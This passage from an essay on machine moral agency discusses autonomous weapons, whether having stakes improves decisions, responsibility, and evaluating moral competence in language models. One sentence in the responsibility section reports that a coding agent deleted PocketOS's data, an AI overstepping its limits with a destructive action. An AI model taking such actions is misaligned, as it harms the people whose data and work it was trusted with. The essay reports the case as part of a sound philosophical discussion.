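Sparrow is more persuasive about advice. The same sentence can be wise when it comes from someone who has lived through a similar decision and banal when printed on a tea towel. Adam might learn more from someone who has had to end a parent's treatment than from a flawless app, because that person can tell him how he may see himself afterwards. An app could collect many such accounts, but it would be passing on other people's experience. Its lack of experience affects what Adam can learn from it and how far he should rely on it, but not whether its answer is correct.

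### Owing someone a decision-maker who feels the weight

If the doctors stop treating Zack, Adam, unlike the app, will have to live with that for the rest of his life. Skerker and colleagues base an argument about war on a similar difference. They think soldiers are permitted to attack each other because each has, in effect, agreed to give up the right not to be a target.

1. Soldiers give up this right only to beings that can have duties to them.
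2. To have such duties, a being must appreciate the value of human life.
3. That appreciation comes from knowing that one will die and from having projects of one's own.
4. No machine has this knowledge or such projects.
5. So an officer who lets a machine choose targets wrongs the soldiers it kills, even if a person would have chosen the same ones.

The agreement is imaginary, and real soldiers might well prefer an enemy machine that never shoots anyone surrendering. Someone could also recognise a duty not to kill because they accept that others have rights, without deeply appreciating what life is worth. A monk indifferent to his own death may still value other people's lives. Future machines might also have lasting projects of their own, though Skerker and colleagues doubt that machines could value such projects.

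The conclusion also depends on the claim that the machine, not the officer, targets the enemy. Skerker and colleagues compare the officer to an accountant who has a client's permission to see private papers but may not pass them to another firm. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Jenkins and Purves had dismissed a related distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons as illusory. In the later paper by Skerker and colleagues, one of the three authors admits to not finding death by robot worse than death by terrorist.

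The weight of a decision also harms the person who bears it. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) counts the burden of having killed among the harms soldiers suffer, and autonomous weapons would spare some of them that burden.

### Whether stakes improve a decision

Someone who will have to live with an irreversible mistake has a reason to recheck their decision, but higher stakes don't reliably improve reasoning. Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong. Students who could win very large sums for correct answers took about 40 per cent longer than students who were not paid for correct answers, but did only slightly better or no better. These stakes were financial, and fear of causing a death may affect reasoning differently.

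Having something at stake can also make decisions worse. The business students who had backed a failing division gave it more money than students who read that someone else had made the original choice. A doctor's fear of guilt could distort a decision in a similar way. Suppose an operation gives a patient a 60 per cent chance of recovery, worth 100, and a 40 per cent chance of death, worth 0. Without the operation, the patient stays in a condition worth 50.

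- Value to the patient: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60
- Value if the surgeon subtracts 30 for the guilt of a death: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−30) = 48

The surgeon who counts the guilt won't operate, even though operating would be better for the patient. Courts exclude judges who have a personal interest in a case for a similar reason. People want a judge to care about getting the decision right, which is different from having something to gain or lose by it.

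If a machine's choices already match a wise person's, having nothing at stake has not made those choices worse. But it may affect how far we should trust the machine in new situations. A daughter who dreads a mistake in her mother's treatment may keep asking questions when something happens that nobody foresaw, while a machine may act carefully only in situations like those it was trained on. Designers can try to compensate with penalties and required checks.

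### Whether stakes matter for responsibility

The case for requiring stakes is stronger for responsibility. Adam can apologise, try to make amends, and ask for forgiveness. Véliz argues that locking a robot in a cell would only be for show, because a robot does not value freedom. When the coding agent deleted PocketOS's data, it explained its mistake but lost nothing, and only people and companies could put things right.

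In 2007 Sparrow argued that this makes autonomous weapons impermissible. Skerker and colleagues set out his reasoning in steps, which the table shortens.

| Premise | Best objection |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody may wage war unless someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths | Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly |
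| Neither the programmer nor the commander can justly bear it | They are responsible for releasing something that they could not predict |
| The machine cannot bear it either | A machine might respond to blame by changing its behaviour, which is part of what blame is for |

Sparrow's later paper supports the objection about programmers and commanders. It accepts that AI's designers, users or both become responsible for whatever it does in circumstances they could not anticipate. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot would need to interpret blame and react appropriately. But changing one's behaviour is not the same as answering for what one did. In *The Testimony Gap* (2025), Sparrow and colleagues still say that nobody can ever hold a machine morally responsible for its outputs.

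This does not mean that the decision-maker itself must have something at stake. Someone else can answer for the harm, as a dog's owner can for a bite, or a company can by paying for damage its software causes. Having someone else answer works less well when the harm can't be undone, because money may not make up for a death, and the family may want someone to acknowledge the wrong. A doctor who examines a machine's advice before adopting it could acknowledge the wrong. A doctor who approves hundreds of recommendations without reading them could take the blame, but would not have weighed the consequences.

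Having no stake in a decision therefore bears directly on responsibility for it, but affects the decision's quality only by changing how much care and attention it gets.

### Testing competence instead of an inner life

Researchers can test some of what is in dispute without settling whether machines feel anything. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Julia Haas and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026, distinguishes moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. A model could meet this definition of competence without having feelings or anything at stake.

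The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction between competence, which is what speakers know about their language, and performance, which is what they say on a given occasion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people often use competence to explain performance. A tired speaker who makes a grammatical mistake still knows the grammar. With language models, researchers worry more about the opposite case, where a model gives good answers without the competence that would explain them.

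Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to testing for competence:

- A model may imitate moral reasoning without the competence behind it, which they call the facsimile problem.
- Moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, including some that are not moral.
- People around the world hold different moral views, so a test for a model that they all use cannot assume a single right answer.

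They propose combining adversarial tests with confirmatory ones. Adversarial tests use cases that would expose imitation. In one of their examples, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. A competent answer might discuss what it would mean for the man to be both the child's biological father and its grandfather, whereas an objection to incest would be a response to a superficial resemblance. Confirmatory tests provide positive evidence that the relevant considerations produced the answer. For Adam's app, a researcher could vary Zack's wishes, his prospects and the number of people waiting for organs, and check whether the advice changed when it should.

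Such tests matter most before people hand serious decisions to machines. UAB Reporter gives the example of allocating organs for transplant, and quotes the researchers' view that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. A model that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons may fail when the cases change.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports that morally irrelevant changes to a case affected how many moral features eight models listed, but hardly affected the content of their lists. This is early evidence that models can pick out what matters, which is necessary but not sufficient for weighing.

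*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring moral competence by structural conditions instead of comparing models with people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that current models lack moral competence if it also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Testing which facts change a model's answer could not show that the model had moral competence in this stricter sense.

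### Which moral theories make these arguments matter

How much these arguments matter depends on what a moral theory evaluates.

| Theory | Effect on the arguments |
| --- | --- |
| Consequentialism | Reasons, feelings and stakes matter only through their results |
| Ross's theory of duties | Motives don't affect whether an act is right, but do affect whether it is morally good |
| Kant's ethics | Acting for the right reason is essential to moral worth, but sympathy is not |
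| Aristotle's ethics | Good motives and feelings are part of practical wisdom, so the lack of them is decisive |
| Hume's ethics, as Véliz applies it | A being without feelings has no moral motivation, so sentience is decisive |
| Contract theories | Stakes are decisive if people would reasonably insist on a decision-maker who shares their vulnerability |

If all else is equal, a consequentialist should prefer a machine that chooses the wrong target 5 per cent of the time to a soldier who does so 20 per cent of the time. But they would also have to count other effects, such as the possibility that leaders would start more wars if machines did the fighting.

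Kant's example of a shopkeeper shows the difference between right action and moral worth. The shopkeeper charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business. He does what duty requires, so he wrongs no customer, but his action has no moral worth. A machine that charged fair prices would likewise wrong nobody. For its action to have moral worth, it would have to act because honesty is a duty, and Kant thought that only a free and rational being could do that. He also held that someone who helps others from duty, without any sympathy, acts with moral worth. On Kant's theory, Véliz's argument from feeling is therefore weak against a machine, but the argument from reasons is strong.

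Theories of responsibility differ in the same way. Semler's nonconscious agent can be responsible if responsibility depends on recognising and responding to moral reasons. Philosophers such as P. F. Strawson and David Shoemaker give emotions such as resentment a central place, and Semler accepts that her argument will not convince people who hold such views.
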